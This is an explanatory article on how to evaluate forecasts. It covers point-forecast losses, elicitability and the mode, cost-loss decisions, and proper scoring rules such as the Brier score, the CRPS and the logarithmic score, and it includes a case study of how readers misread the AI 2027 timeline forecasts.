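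Mr. Bayes changes his forecast to suit the loss function. He forecasts $\sigma_t^2$ for squared error, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$ for absolute error, $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ for relative error and an unrealistically small $10^{-10}$ for percentage error. He ties with the statistician on squared error and beats everyone on the other three. His beliefs about tomorrow are the same in all four cases, yet his forecast for relative error is about five times his forecast for absolute error. If the loss function isn't announced beforehand, a ranking of point forecasts partly measures who guessed it correctly.

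Percentage error deserves particular suspicion because many businesses use it. In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents did. Gneiting's general result is that the best forecast under percentage error is the median of the distribution after weighting each outcome $y$ by $1/y$. For the repair costs, this median is 3.7, and the actual cost would exceed it 84% of the time, so a firm that rewards its planners for low percentage errors encourages them to forecast low. Under relative error, the best forecast is 27.2.

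The Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a daily maximum temperature without a policy on which point of the distribution to issue, according to Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*. A team there approached the choice by considering which errors the public seemed to mind. Five errors of 1 °C were preferable to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C. Because any huge miss does about the same damage to a forecaster's reputation, a 9 °C error followed by a perfect forecast was preferable to errors of 8 °C and 4 °C.

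Absolute error gets the first preference wrong (an average of 1 against 0.8), and squared error gets the second wrong (40.5 against 40). The Bureau chose the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)^2 & \text{if } |x-y| \le a \\ a|x-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 & \text{if } |x-y| > a \end{cases}$$

The Huber loss with $a = 3$ °C satisfies both preferences. The point forecast that minimizes its expected value is the Huber mean, a compromise between the median and the mean. Taggart acknowledges that the evidence about the public's preferences was anecdotal, but a rough statement of how serious different errors are is more useful to a forecaster than none.

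### Asking for a summary and scoring it fairly

Instead of announcing a loss, an evaluator can ask for a particular summary, for example "give the mean of your distribution". The evaluator then needs a scoring function under which an honest answer is also the best answer. Write $T(F)$ for the summary $T$ of the distribution $F$. A scoring function $S$ is **consistent** for $T$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(T(F),Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_F[S(x,Y)]$$

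for every forecast $x$ and every distribution $F$ that the forecaster might hold. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does as well as $T(F)$. (The word "strictly" matters, since giving everyone a score of zero is consistent for anything.) A summary is **elicitable** if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it.

The mean and the quantiles are elicitable, and each has a whole family of consistent functions. Gneiting shows that, under mild conditions, the family for the mean consists of the Bregman functions

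$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$$

where $\phi$ is any convex function. Taking $\phi(x) = x^2$ gives squared error. For positive quantities, $\phi(x) = -\ln x$ gives $y/x - \ln(y/x) - 1$, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast.

Both of these functions give the true mean the lowest expected penalty, but they can rank other forecasts differently. Suppose two people forecast the repair cost, whose mean is 16.5, and one says 3.7 while the other says 35. The first does better on squared error, with an expected penalty 164 above the minimum against 343 for the second. The second does much better on the ratio-based function, with an expected penalty 0.22 above the minimum against 1.98 for the first. So an evaluator who asks for means still has to decide whether absolute or proportional misses matter more, and should announce that choice before the forecasts come in.

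For the $\tau$ quantile, the consistent functions are the quantile loss and its relatives,

$$S(x,y) = (\mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\} - \tau)(g(x) - g(y))$$

where $g$ is a nondecreasing function and $\mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when $x \ge y$ and 0 otherwise. Strict consistency needs $g$ to be strictly increasing. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $g(x) = \ln x$, this is half the absolute error of the logarithms, so an evaluator can take logarithms of skewed data and still ask for the median. The same step is not safe with squared error. The forecast that minimises the squared error of the logarithms is $e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln Y]}$, which is 10 for the repair costs and not the mean of 16.5.

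Some familiar summaries have no strictly consistent scoring function. If one forecast has the lowest expected penalty under two distributions, it also has the lowest under any mixture of them, because the expected penalty under the mixture is a weighted average of the other two. An elicitable summary that has the same value for two distributions must therefore have that value for any mixture of them. The variance doesn't have this property. The two-peak temperature forecast mixes two Gaussians that each have variance 1, centred on −3 °C and 3 °C, but its own variance is 7.75. Expected shortfall, a summary of the tail popular in finance, isn't elicitable either.

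The variance is not directly elicitable, but an evaluator can elicit the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$ and compute the variance as $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - (\mathbb{E}[Y])^2$. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) call this indirect elicitation in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*.

### Why nobody can score the mode properly

Many readers assume that a forecast is the most likely outcome, which is the mode. For counts, such as the number of hurricanes in a season, an evaluator can check mode forecasts with the zero-one loss, which is 0 for an exact hit and 1 otherwise. The expected loss for a forecast $x$ is $1 - \Pr(Y=x)$, which is lowest when $x$ is the most probable count. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) reports that this loss is essentially the only strictly consistent choice for the mode of counts.

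With a continuous quantity, an exact hit has probability zero, so every forecast gets a penalty of 1. The natural fix is to count a forecast as a hit if it falls within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the outcome. The best forecast is then the middle of the most probable interval of width $2\varepsilon$, and this midpoint can be far from the mode. For the repair costs, the best forecast is $\sqrt{13.5+\varepsilon^2}$, which is 3.8 for a tolerance of 1, 6.2 for a tolerance of 5, and 10.7, above the median, for a tolerance of 10.

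Shrinking the tolerance brings the target closer to the mode but leaves very few outcomes inside the interval. Claudio Heinrich tested this in 2014 on a mixture of Gaussians with one peak slightly higher than the other. Dearborn and Frongillo report that he tried six tolerances from 0.5 down to 0.001, with 1,000 simulated samples for each. At every tolerance, the estimate was nearer to the true mode than to the lower peak in at most 438 of the 1,000 samples, fewer than the 500 or so expected from choosing a peak at random.

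Heinrich (2014) also proved that no better score for the mode exists, because the mode is not elicitable if the true distribution can have any density. The proof uses densities with a very tall, very thin peak that contains almost no probability, so outcomes hardly ever fall near the mode. A practitioner could reasonably reply that real forecasts don't have such peaks.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler closed this gap by showing that the mode still isn't elicitable when every density is continuous and has only one peak. A distribution that is almost flat between 0 and 10, with a slight hump at 3, has its mode at 3, so a strictly consistent score would have to give a forecast of 3 a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 7. If the hump were at 7 instead, the forecast of 7 would need the lower expected penalty. But as the hump shrinks, both distributions approach the same flat one, where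 the two expected penalties have to be equal. Repeating the argument over different intervals shows that, for almost every outcome, the penalty can't depend on the forecast, which makes the score useless.

The indirect route that rescues the variance is closed too. Dearborn and Frongillo proved that no finite list of ordinary elicitable summaries is enough to work out the mode, even if the distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with the same variance. (Their proof covers summaries that also satisfy a technical condition, identifiability, which means, the quantiles and nearly all other natural examples meet.)

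These theorems apply to broad classes of distributions. If everyone agrees that a distribution is symmetric with one peak, its mode equals its median, and absolute error can score both. The choice of summary matters when the distribution is skewed, and a forecaster can still report the mode then as a description. The Bank of England's August 2019 Inflation Report gave the mean, the median and the mode. An evaluator could compare the Bank's record with another forecaster's using squared error for the means and absolute error for the medians, but has no such score for the modes.

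The mode also depends on the scale the forecaster uses for the outcome. The repair cost has its mode at 3.7, but the logarithm of the cost has its mode at $\ln 10$, which corresponds to a cost of 10. The median corresponds to a cost of 10 on both scales.

Scenarios are affected in a similar way. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview about a widely read scenario of future AI development, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains how this happens. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. If the months are independent, the most likely sequence over three years has no strange events, with a probability of 33%. But the most likely number of strange events is one, at 37%, and the chance of at least one is 67%. Lifland thinks the scenario probably should have included more strange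 events.

### AI 2027 and the year that was a mode

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) became a public example of people mixing up summaries of a forecast. It describes AI systems that automate AI research and go on to surpass humans at everything, with the decisive steps in 2027. Many readers took 2027 as the date the authors expected.

The scenario's 2027 date was closer to the team's mode. It was also the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. According to Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, was 2031. One would expect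 the median of an arrival date to be later than the mode, because the event can't happen in the past but may be long delayed. This gives the distribution a long right tail, like that of the repair costs.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed their forecast back. The Irish Examiner wrote in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the lead author had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027.

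The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several papers had compared the old mode with a new model's output under median parameters, and that one had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The default parameters on the model's website were also Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. The authors took some of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong, according to a comment by one of the authors under the article.

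The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Counting from 2027 adds another year. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, about three and a half years, and counting from 2027 would more than double that. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the one in the articles, was already 2030.

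The AI Futures Project warns that running a model on median parameters sometimes gives a significantly different result from the median of many simulations with randomly drawn parameters. Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A model that uses the median date for each will put the milestone at the end of 2030. But the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%, so the true median is later. If either breakthrough alone were enough, the chance would be 75% and the true median would be earlier. The median input is guaranteed to give the median output when there is only one uncertain input and the output always rises with it, but not when there are several uncertain inputs. The safe procedure is to draw all the inputs at random many times and take the median of the outputs.

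Since then the forecasts have moved back towards the original year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. One of their simple models gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher, a difference of only two months, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters.

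A probability by a stated date is much harder to misread than a single year such as "2027", because the reader doesn't have to guess whether it is a mean, median or mode. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, similarly recommends reporting two points of the distribution from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, such as a 20% chance by one year and an 80% chance by another, and never just the year with a 50% chance.

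The same survey shows why almost nobody reports a mean for arrival dates. Respondents estimated how many years it would take until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but a few gigantic answers raised the mean to about 784,000. Likewise, an individual forecaster who gives even a 1% chance that an event will never happen has no finite mean date for it, but can still have a finite median.

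### When the decision depends on a threshold

Many people who use forecasts don't need a best guess. They need to decide whether to protect themselves against an event, such as frost on a road or a river above its banks. The simplest model of this choice, which Taggart calls the classical cost-loss model, has two numbers. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss $L$. If the event has probability $p$, the expected cost of doing nothing is $pL$, so someone who wants the lowest average cost should act when $pL > C$, or

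$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a council can grit a road for £1,000, and ice on an untreated road costs £10,000 in accidents and delays. The council should grit when the probability of a temperature below 0 °C is more than 10%. The forecasts for Monday and Tuesday are both Gaussian with mean 3 °C, with standard deviations of 1 °C on Monday and 3 °C on Tuesday. The mean, the median and the mode are 3 °C on both days, but that probability is 0.1% on Monday and 16% on Tuesday. Gritting on Monday would waste almost the whole £1,000. Leaving the road untreated on Tuesday would have an expected cost of about £1,600.

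No rule based on the mean, the median or the mode could distinguish these two days. With a skewed forecast, these summaries can also mislead. Suppose a repair bill above 30 would bankrupt a small firm. The mode of 3.7, the median of 10 and the mean of 16.5 are all below 30, but the probability of a bill above 30 is nearly 14%. The firm should therefore buy insurance against such a bill whenever the premium is less than that share of the loss.

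The median is enough for a user with $C/L = 0.5$, who only needs to know whether the event is more likely than not. A user with a different ratio needs the $1 - C/L$ quantile, because the probability of exceeding a threshold is greater than $C/L$ when that quantile lies above the threshold. For the firm with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, this is the 0.9 quantile, which is 36. That is above the threshold of 30, so the firm should buy the insurance.

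The model is simplified. Protection often prevents only part of the loss, in which case $L$ should be the part it prevents. A flood 2 m above the banks does more damage than one 2 cm above them, and a firm that can't survive a single large loss should act at a lower probability than $C/L$. A model that accounts for these things still needs probabilities as input.

A forecaster with one client can ask for the client's costs and issue the one quantile or exceedance probability that the client's decision depends on. A public forecaster serves many users, such as road crews, farmers and festival organisers, who have different thresholds and different ratios of cost to loss. The public forecaster therefore has to publish the distribution, or at least the exceedance probabilities for a range of thresholds.

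## Choosing a score for the whole distribution

A scoring rule $S(F,y)$ gives the penalty for issuing the predictive distribution $F$ when the outcome is $y$. The evaluator averages this penalty over many forecasts and prefers the forecaster with the lower average. Some papers treat scores as rewards, which only reverses the signs. The score should not let forecasters lower their expected penalty by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe.

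### How a bad score pays people to exaggerate

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain and reports a probability $q$. The evaluator charges the plain gap between the report and the event, which is $1-q$ if it rains and $q$ if it stays dry. The forecaster's expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

The average penalty keeps falling as the stated probability of rain, $q$, rises to 1. An honest report receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a claim that rain is certain receives 0.30. Forecasters who think rain is more likely than not minimize their expected penalty by calling it certain, so the evaluator receives yes-or-no forecasts.

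Squaring the gap removes the incentive. The expected penalty becomes

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$$

which is lowest at the honest answer, $q = 0.7$.

A scoring rule is **proper** if, for every distribution $G$ that a forecaster might believe and every alternative report $F$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[S(G,Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[S(F,Y)]$$

A proper score is **strictly proper** if the two sides of the inequality are equal only when $F = G$. This applies the idea behind consistent scoring functions to the whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the squared error of a forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecast with the right mean gets the same expected score even if the rest of its distribution is wrong.

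Improper scores for continuous quantities can look sensible. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses one that rewards the forecaster with the forecast density at the outcome. The two-peak temperature forecast from earlier puts 75% of the probability around −3 °C and 25% around 3 °C. A forecaster who believes it scores 0.18 on average by reporting it, but almost 0.30 by reporting a thin spike at −3 °C instead.

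Another unsuitable score adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean, to penalise both vagueness and inaccuracy. In the same example, an honest report has an expected penalty of $7.75 + 7.75 = 15.5$. A forecaster who reports −1.5 °C with complete certainty has an expected penalty of only 7.75, so the score rewards a forecast that this ensemble should have ruled out.

Strict propriety also helps when comparing honest forecasters. If one forecaster knows everything another knows plus something relevant, and both use their information optimally, the better-informed one has the better expected score (*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, 2026).

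### The Brier score and the quantile loss

The Brier score is the squared penalty from the rain example. For a forecast probability $p$ and an event $o$ that is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't,

$$\text{Brier} = (p-o)^2$$

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score for the same event is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Both scores are strictly proper. Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

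The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event occurs that the forecaster had almost ruled out. Lowering the forecast probability of that event from 1% to 0.01% raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.9998, but doubles the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 9.2. If the forecast probability was zero, the logarithmic score is infinite.

The cost-loss model can help an evaluator choose between the Brier and logarithmic scores. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that, under mild conditions, a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different ratios $q$ of protection cost to avoidable loss. The Brier score weights all ratios equally. The logarithmic score gives them weight $1/[q(1-q)]$, so a user with a ratio of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.5. An evaluator whose users take cheap precautions against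 disasters therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

The quantile loss, with slopes $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, does the same for a single quantile. Two quantile losses together give the interval score. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, this score is the width $u-l$ plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval.

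The two-peak forecast has an 80% interval from about −4.1 to 3.3 °C. Its interval score is 7.4 °C for any outcome inside that range, and each degree outside adds 10 °C. An outcome of 0 °C, in the trough between the peaks, therefore gets the same score as one of −3 °C. The interval score uses only two quantile levels, while the CRPS uses all of them, as *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains for financial portfolios.

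### Three ways to write the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has three equivalent formulas, which Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, set side by side:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CRPS}(F,y) &= \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx \\
&= 2\int_0^1 S_\tau\left(F^{-1}(\tau),y\right)d\tau \\
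&= \mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|
\end{aligned}$$

Here $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the $\tau$ quantile, $S_\tau$ is the quantile loss, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast.

The top line adds up the Brier scores for "the outcome is at or below $x$" over every possible threshold $x$. The middle line adds up the quantile losses over every probability level. The bottom line subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast from the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. Without that subtraction, a forecaster would always get the best expected score by reporting a single number, the median.

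A simplified storm forecast makes it easy to check that the formulas agree. It gives a 75% chance of exactly −3 °C and a 25% chance of exactly 3 °C, and the outcome is −3 °C.

- **Thresholds:** for every $x$ between −3 and 3, the forecast probability of being at or below $x$ is 0.75 and the event happened. The Brier score is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ over a range of 6 °C, which gives 0.375.
- **Quantiles:** the quantiles up to $\tau = 0.75$ are exactly right. Each higher one is 6 °C too high and costs $6(1-\tau)$. The integral from 0.75 to 1 is 0.1875, and doubling it gives 0.375.
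- **Distances:** a draw is on average $0.25\times 6 = 1.5$ °C from the outcome. Two draws are on average $0.375\times 6 = 2.25$ °C apart. Then $1.5 - 1.125 = 0.375$.

The CRPS is in the unit of the outcome, here degrees. If a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its absolute error, so an evaluator can compare a point forecast and a distribution directly. The CRPS can also be computed without a density, which matters for rainfall because the forecast often gives a positive probability to exactly zero.

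The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. This condition excludes any arrival-date forecast with a 1% chance of "never". The CDF of such a forecast levels off at 0.99, so the integral over all later dates is infinite. Stopping the integral at a fixed year avoids the problem.

### The logarithmic score

For a continuous quantity, the logarithmic score uses the forecast density $f$ at the outcome:

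$$\text{LogS}(F,y) = -\ln f(y)$$

If one forecaster gives the outcome twice the density that another does, the first forecaster's logarithmic score is lower by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, regardless of the densities they give to other values. A single score means little on its own because it depends on the unit. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 0.59 to every score but leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

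The logarithmic score is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome, and it is essentially the only proper score with this property. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo's argument that only the probability close to the true value should count, and they report that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. The disagreement matters for forecasts with two peaks.

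### Scoring the two-peak forecast

Two forecasters predict next Tuesday's temperature. One issues the true distribution, $0.75\,N(-3,1)+0.25\,N(3,1)$, and the other issues a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, $N(-1.5,\,7.75)$.

For the true distribution, outcomes behave like further draws from the forecast, so $\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$ equals $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$ and the expected CRPS is half of that. Two draws come from the same peak with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2 = 0.625$, and are then $2/\sqrt{\pi} = 1.128$ °C apart on average. Otherwise they are 6 °C apart on average. The expected CRPS is

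$$\tfrac12(0.625\times1.128+0.375\times6) = 1.48$$

For the Gaussian, the difference between a forecast draw and the outcome is itself Gaussian within each case. It is $N(1.5,\,8.75)$ when the storm misses and $N(-4.5,\,8.75)$ when it hits. The average size of an $N(m,s^2)$ variable is

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-m^2/2s^2} + m\left[1-2\Phi(-m/s)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian CDF. This gives 2.657 and 4.665, with a weighted average of 3.159. Half the average distance between two draws from the forecast is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} = 2.784/1.772 = 1.571$. The expected CRPS is therefore $3.159-1.571 = 1.59$.

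A single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 has an expected logarithmic score of $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e) = 1.419$. Not knowing which peak will occur adds $-0.75\ln0.75-0.25\ln0.25 = 0.562$, for a total of 1.981. A tiny overlap between the peaks reduces the two-peaked forecast's expected score to 1.978, or 1.98. The Gaussian forecast's expected score is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\times7.75)+\tfrac12 = 2.44$.

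| Forecast | Expected CRPS (°C) | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 1.48 | 1.98 |
| True distribution, blurred with a 1.27 °C kernel | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and variance | 1.59 | 2.44 |

The middle row shows this distribution smoothed with the Scott's rule bandwidth for 50 members, ignoring sampling variation. Both scores rank the three forecasts correctly. But the Gaussian's CRPS is only 7.5% above the best possible value, a small penalty for a forecast that fills in the whole trough between the peaks.

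### The experiment that counted against the CRPS

Bertossa and colleagues tested both scores on 50-member ensembles drawn from this distribution. They turned each ensemble into a density in two ways, with a fitted Gaussian and with a kernel density estimate. They then averaged the scores over 1,000 ensembles for a range of possible outcomes.

They wanted a score that would be good for outcomes near either peak and bad for outcomes in the trough. The logarithmic score of the kernel estimate behaved this way, but the CRPS scored an outcome in the trough, at 0 °C, better than one near a peak, at 3 °C, even when the forecast was the true distribution.

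They also tried both scores for post-processing, which means correcting a forecast's known errors before issuing it. They moved both peaks of the forecast 1.5 °C to the left, then searched for the shift and change of spread that gave the best average score. With the logarithmic score, the corrected kernel estimate came very close to the truth. With the CRPS, it was too wide and both peaks were too far to the right.

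Finally, they found that an evaluator would need about 70 forecast sets with the logarithmic score, but more than 16,000 with the CRPS, before the kernel estimate's advantage over the Gaussian was clear at the 95% level. Bertossa and colleagues concluded that the CRPS can't clearly separate Gaussian from non-Gaussian methods even when the underlying process is strongly bimodal, and that forecasters need new scores.

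### Is the CRPS really unsuitable?

An evaluator compares different forecasts for the same outcome, so the complaint about the trough, which rests on comparing two outcomes under one forecast, is weaker than it looks. Adding an amount that depends only on the outcome doesn't change how forecasts compare, and Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores that differ in this way as equivalent. For example, adding a penalty to the CRPS for all outcomes near 0 °C would make it "resolve" the trough but leave the ranking of forecasters unchanged.

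What matters is which forecast wins at each outcome.

| Outcome | CRPS, true distribution | CRPS, Gaussian | Log score, true distribution | Log score, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 °C | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 2.09 |
| 0 °C | 1.52 | 0.97 | 5.42 | 2.09 |
| 3 °C | 3.22 | 3.05 | 2.31 | 3.25 |

When the observed temperature is 3 °C, the centre of one of the true distribution's peaks, the Gaussian has a better CRPS than the true distribution. This is because the Gaussian puts more probability between the peaks, which is closer to 3 °C than the probability around −3 °C. Averaged over days when the storm hits, the true distribution's CRPS is 0.21 worse than the Gaussian's, but on days when the storm misses, it is 0.22 better. Misses are three times as common, so the true distribution has the better average CRPS overall.

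The true distribution gets the better logarithmic score, by 0.45 on average when the storm misses and 0.51 when it hits. The CRPS is strictly proper, so the true distribution also scores better on it in the long run, but the CRPS has less statistical power here, so more forecasts are needed to show the difference.

How much less data the logarithmic score needs than the CRPS depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. Suppose the evaluator scores the true distribution and the Gaussian on the same outcomes and takes the difference each day. The expected gap then reaches two standard errors after about 22 independent outcomes with the CRPS and 9 with the logarithmic score. If the evaluator instead treats the two average scores as if they came from different days, the numbers are about 800 and 20. Most of the variation in the CRPS comes from whether the storm hit, which raises or lowers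 both forecasts' scores together, so pairing the scores removes it.

Bertossa and colleagues seem to have used the less efficient test, since they describe it in terms of the variance of the mean scores. Their experiment also involved imperfect kernel estimates and a round of post-processing, so their 16,000 isn't directly comparable with either figure. But that number is no reason to think an evaluator needs decades of forecasts to detect a second peak with the CRPS. Any comparison of forecasters should pair the scores, which takes no extra work.

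The post-processing result is harder to explain. If a forecast is a blurred copy of the true distribution, with the right weights and the right distance between the peaks, the difference between a draw from it and the outcome is symmetric around zero, so any sideways shift increases the expected CRPS. The CRPS alone therefore doesn't explain the shift to the right, and something else in the procedure, perhaps the joint adjustment of shift and spread, must have contributed. Bertossa and colleagues note that even the good result for the logarithmic score was somewhat sensitive to the kind of bias they started with.

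Their preference for the logarithmic score also depends on ensemble size. With fewer than about 15 members, the CRPS was the first score to show a significant difference between the two methods.

### What the logarithmic score costs

The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast when the outcome is an outlier. Suppose next Tuesday's temperature is 8 °C, five degrees above the upper peak. The two-peak forecast gets a logarithmic score of 14.8 and the Gaussian gets 7.8. This difference cancels the two-peak forecaster's expected advantage from about fifteen ordinary days. With the CRPS, the scores are 8.0 and 7.9, so the day hardly affects the comparison.

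The severe penalty is defensible because the two-peak forecast gives a temperature of 8 °C or more a probability below one in ten million. If such a temperature occurs, the forecaster was wrong about something important. But weather ensembles are often too narrow, and the thin tails of kernel estimates come from the smoothing, not from a judgment about extremes. A ranking that depends on a few such days therefore partly reflects who chose the wider kernel.

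The logarithmic score also requires a density, which causes problems when the data are discrete. In 2005 the organisers of a machine-learning contest on predictive uncertainty used the score for data that took only certain values. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, this encourages entrants to put artificially tall, thin spikes of density on those values. A score based on the CDF removes the incentive, because a spike containing little probability hardly changes the CDF.

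The logarithmic score also gives no credit for probability placed close to the observed value. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls. One forecaster had given 10% to 10 mm and 90% to 9 mm, and another had given 10% to 10 mm and 90% to 100 mm. Both forecasts have a logarithmic score of 2.3, but the CRPS is 0.81 mm for the first and 72.9 mm for the second. A flood manager would also prefer the first forecast.

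Gneiting and Raftery consider this sensitivity to distance "particularly desirable" when forecasts tend to have several peaks, but Bertossa and colleagues found the CRPS inadequate in that situation. Whether the CRPS is suitable depends on how the forecast is used. If a forecast puts a peak one degree off, an estimate of heating demand based on it suffers little, so the forecast should get partial credit. But for studying whether the atmosphere really has two regimes, the CRPS gives too little weight to the trough between the peaks.

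A weakness of the CRPS is that averaging it over unlike cases gives more weight to the more uncertain ones. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, the CRPS is proportional to the standard deviation, so a day with a spread of 5 °C contributes five times as much to the average as a day with a spread of 1 °C. Waghmare and Ziegel mention a rescaled version that corrects for this. Under the logarithmic score, overestimating the spread by 50% incurs the same penalty on both days.

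### When every forecast is somewhat wrong

A strictly proper score guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Real forecasts are all imperfect, and different proper scores can rank them differently even with unlimited data.

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that some of this disagreement is predictable. For example, outcomes might follow a standard Gaussian while two forecasters predict the correct mean, one with twice the true variance and the other with half.

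| Forecast variance | Expected CRPS above the minimum | Expected log score above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the true value | 0.020 | 0.097 |
| Half the true value | 0.014 | 0.153 |

The overconfident forecaster gets the better CRPS, and the vague one gets the better logarithmic score. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, for every family of distributions that differ only in scale, the CRPS penalizes a forecast more for being too wide than for being too narrow. For the logarithmic score, the direction depends on the family, though in most of their examples the penalty is larger for a forecast that is too narrow.

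The same pattern appeared in real data from the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths from many teams. The combined forecast of all teams came first under both scores, but one team rose from sixth under the logarithmic score to second under the CRPS, and another fell from fourth to eighth. Teams with narrow forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the CRPS as under the logarithmic score, and teams with wide forecasts generally ranked no higher.

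Buchweitz and colleagues point out that proper scores are guaranteed to reward honesty only when the forecaster knows the true distribution. A forecaster who suspects that conditions have changed since the training data, but isn't sure how, can sometimes get a better score by biasing the forecast in the direction that the score penalises less. An evaluator who worries more about overconfidence than vagueness should at least check the logarithmic score before choosing the best forecast by CRPS.

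The choice of score also affects how forecasting models are trained, because a score can serve as the training objective. Several recent AI models of the atmosphere were trained using the CRPS, according to *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026). *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025), a paper on combining forecasts, cites evidence that fitting with the CRPS is often more robust than with the logarithmic score, and can give sharper and better-calibrated forecasts when the model is wrong.

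Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether the best way to do well on a score is to train on it. They used TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts a full distribution for one column of a table from the others. They fine-tuned copies of it on different proper scores and compared the results on many datasets.

Part of the test used a family of scores that raises the distances in the CRPS to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 2. The CRPS is the case $\beta = 1$, and higher powers give large errors more weight. The copy trained with $\beta = 0.5$ was among the best for every value of $\beta$ used in the evaluation, while copies trained with larger values often weren't the best on the score they were trained with. The paper suggests this may come from an interaction with the amount of training and other settings, which the experiment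 didn't isolate. A developer can choose the evaluation score to suit users' needs and then try several scores for training.

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a companion benchmark covering 101 datasets, again found that the ranking of models changes with the score, and that models with good point forecasts can rank lower on their distributions. It also found that the gains from further training were consistent in direction but often negligible in size. If two models swap places because of a negligible difference, that is no reason to prefer either. Rankings can disagree much more in other cases. The paper cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which the rankings from the Brier score and the logarithmic score had a correlation of only 0.15.

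### Matching the score to the purpose

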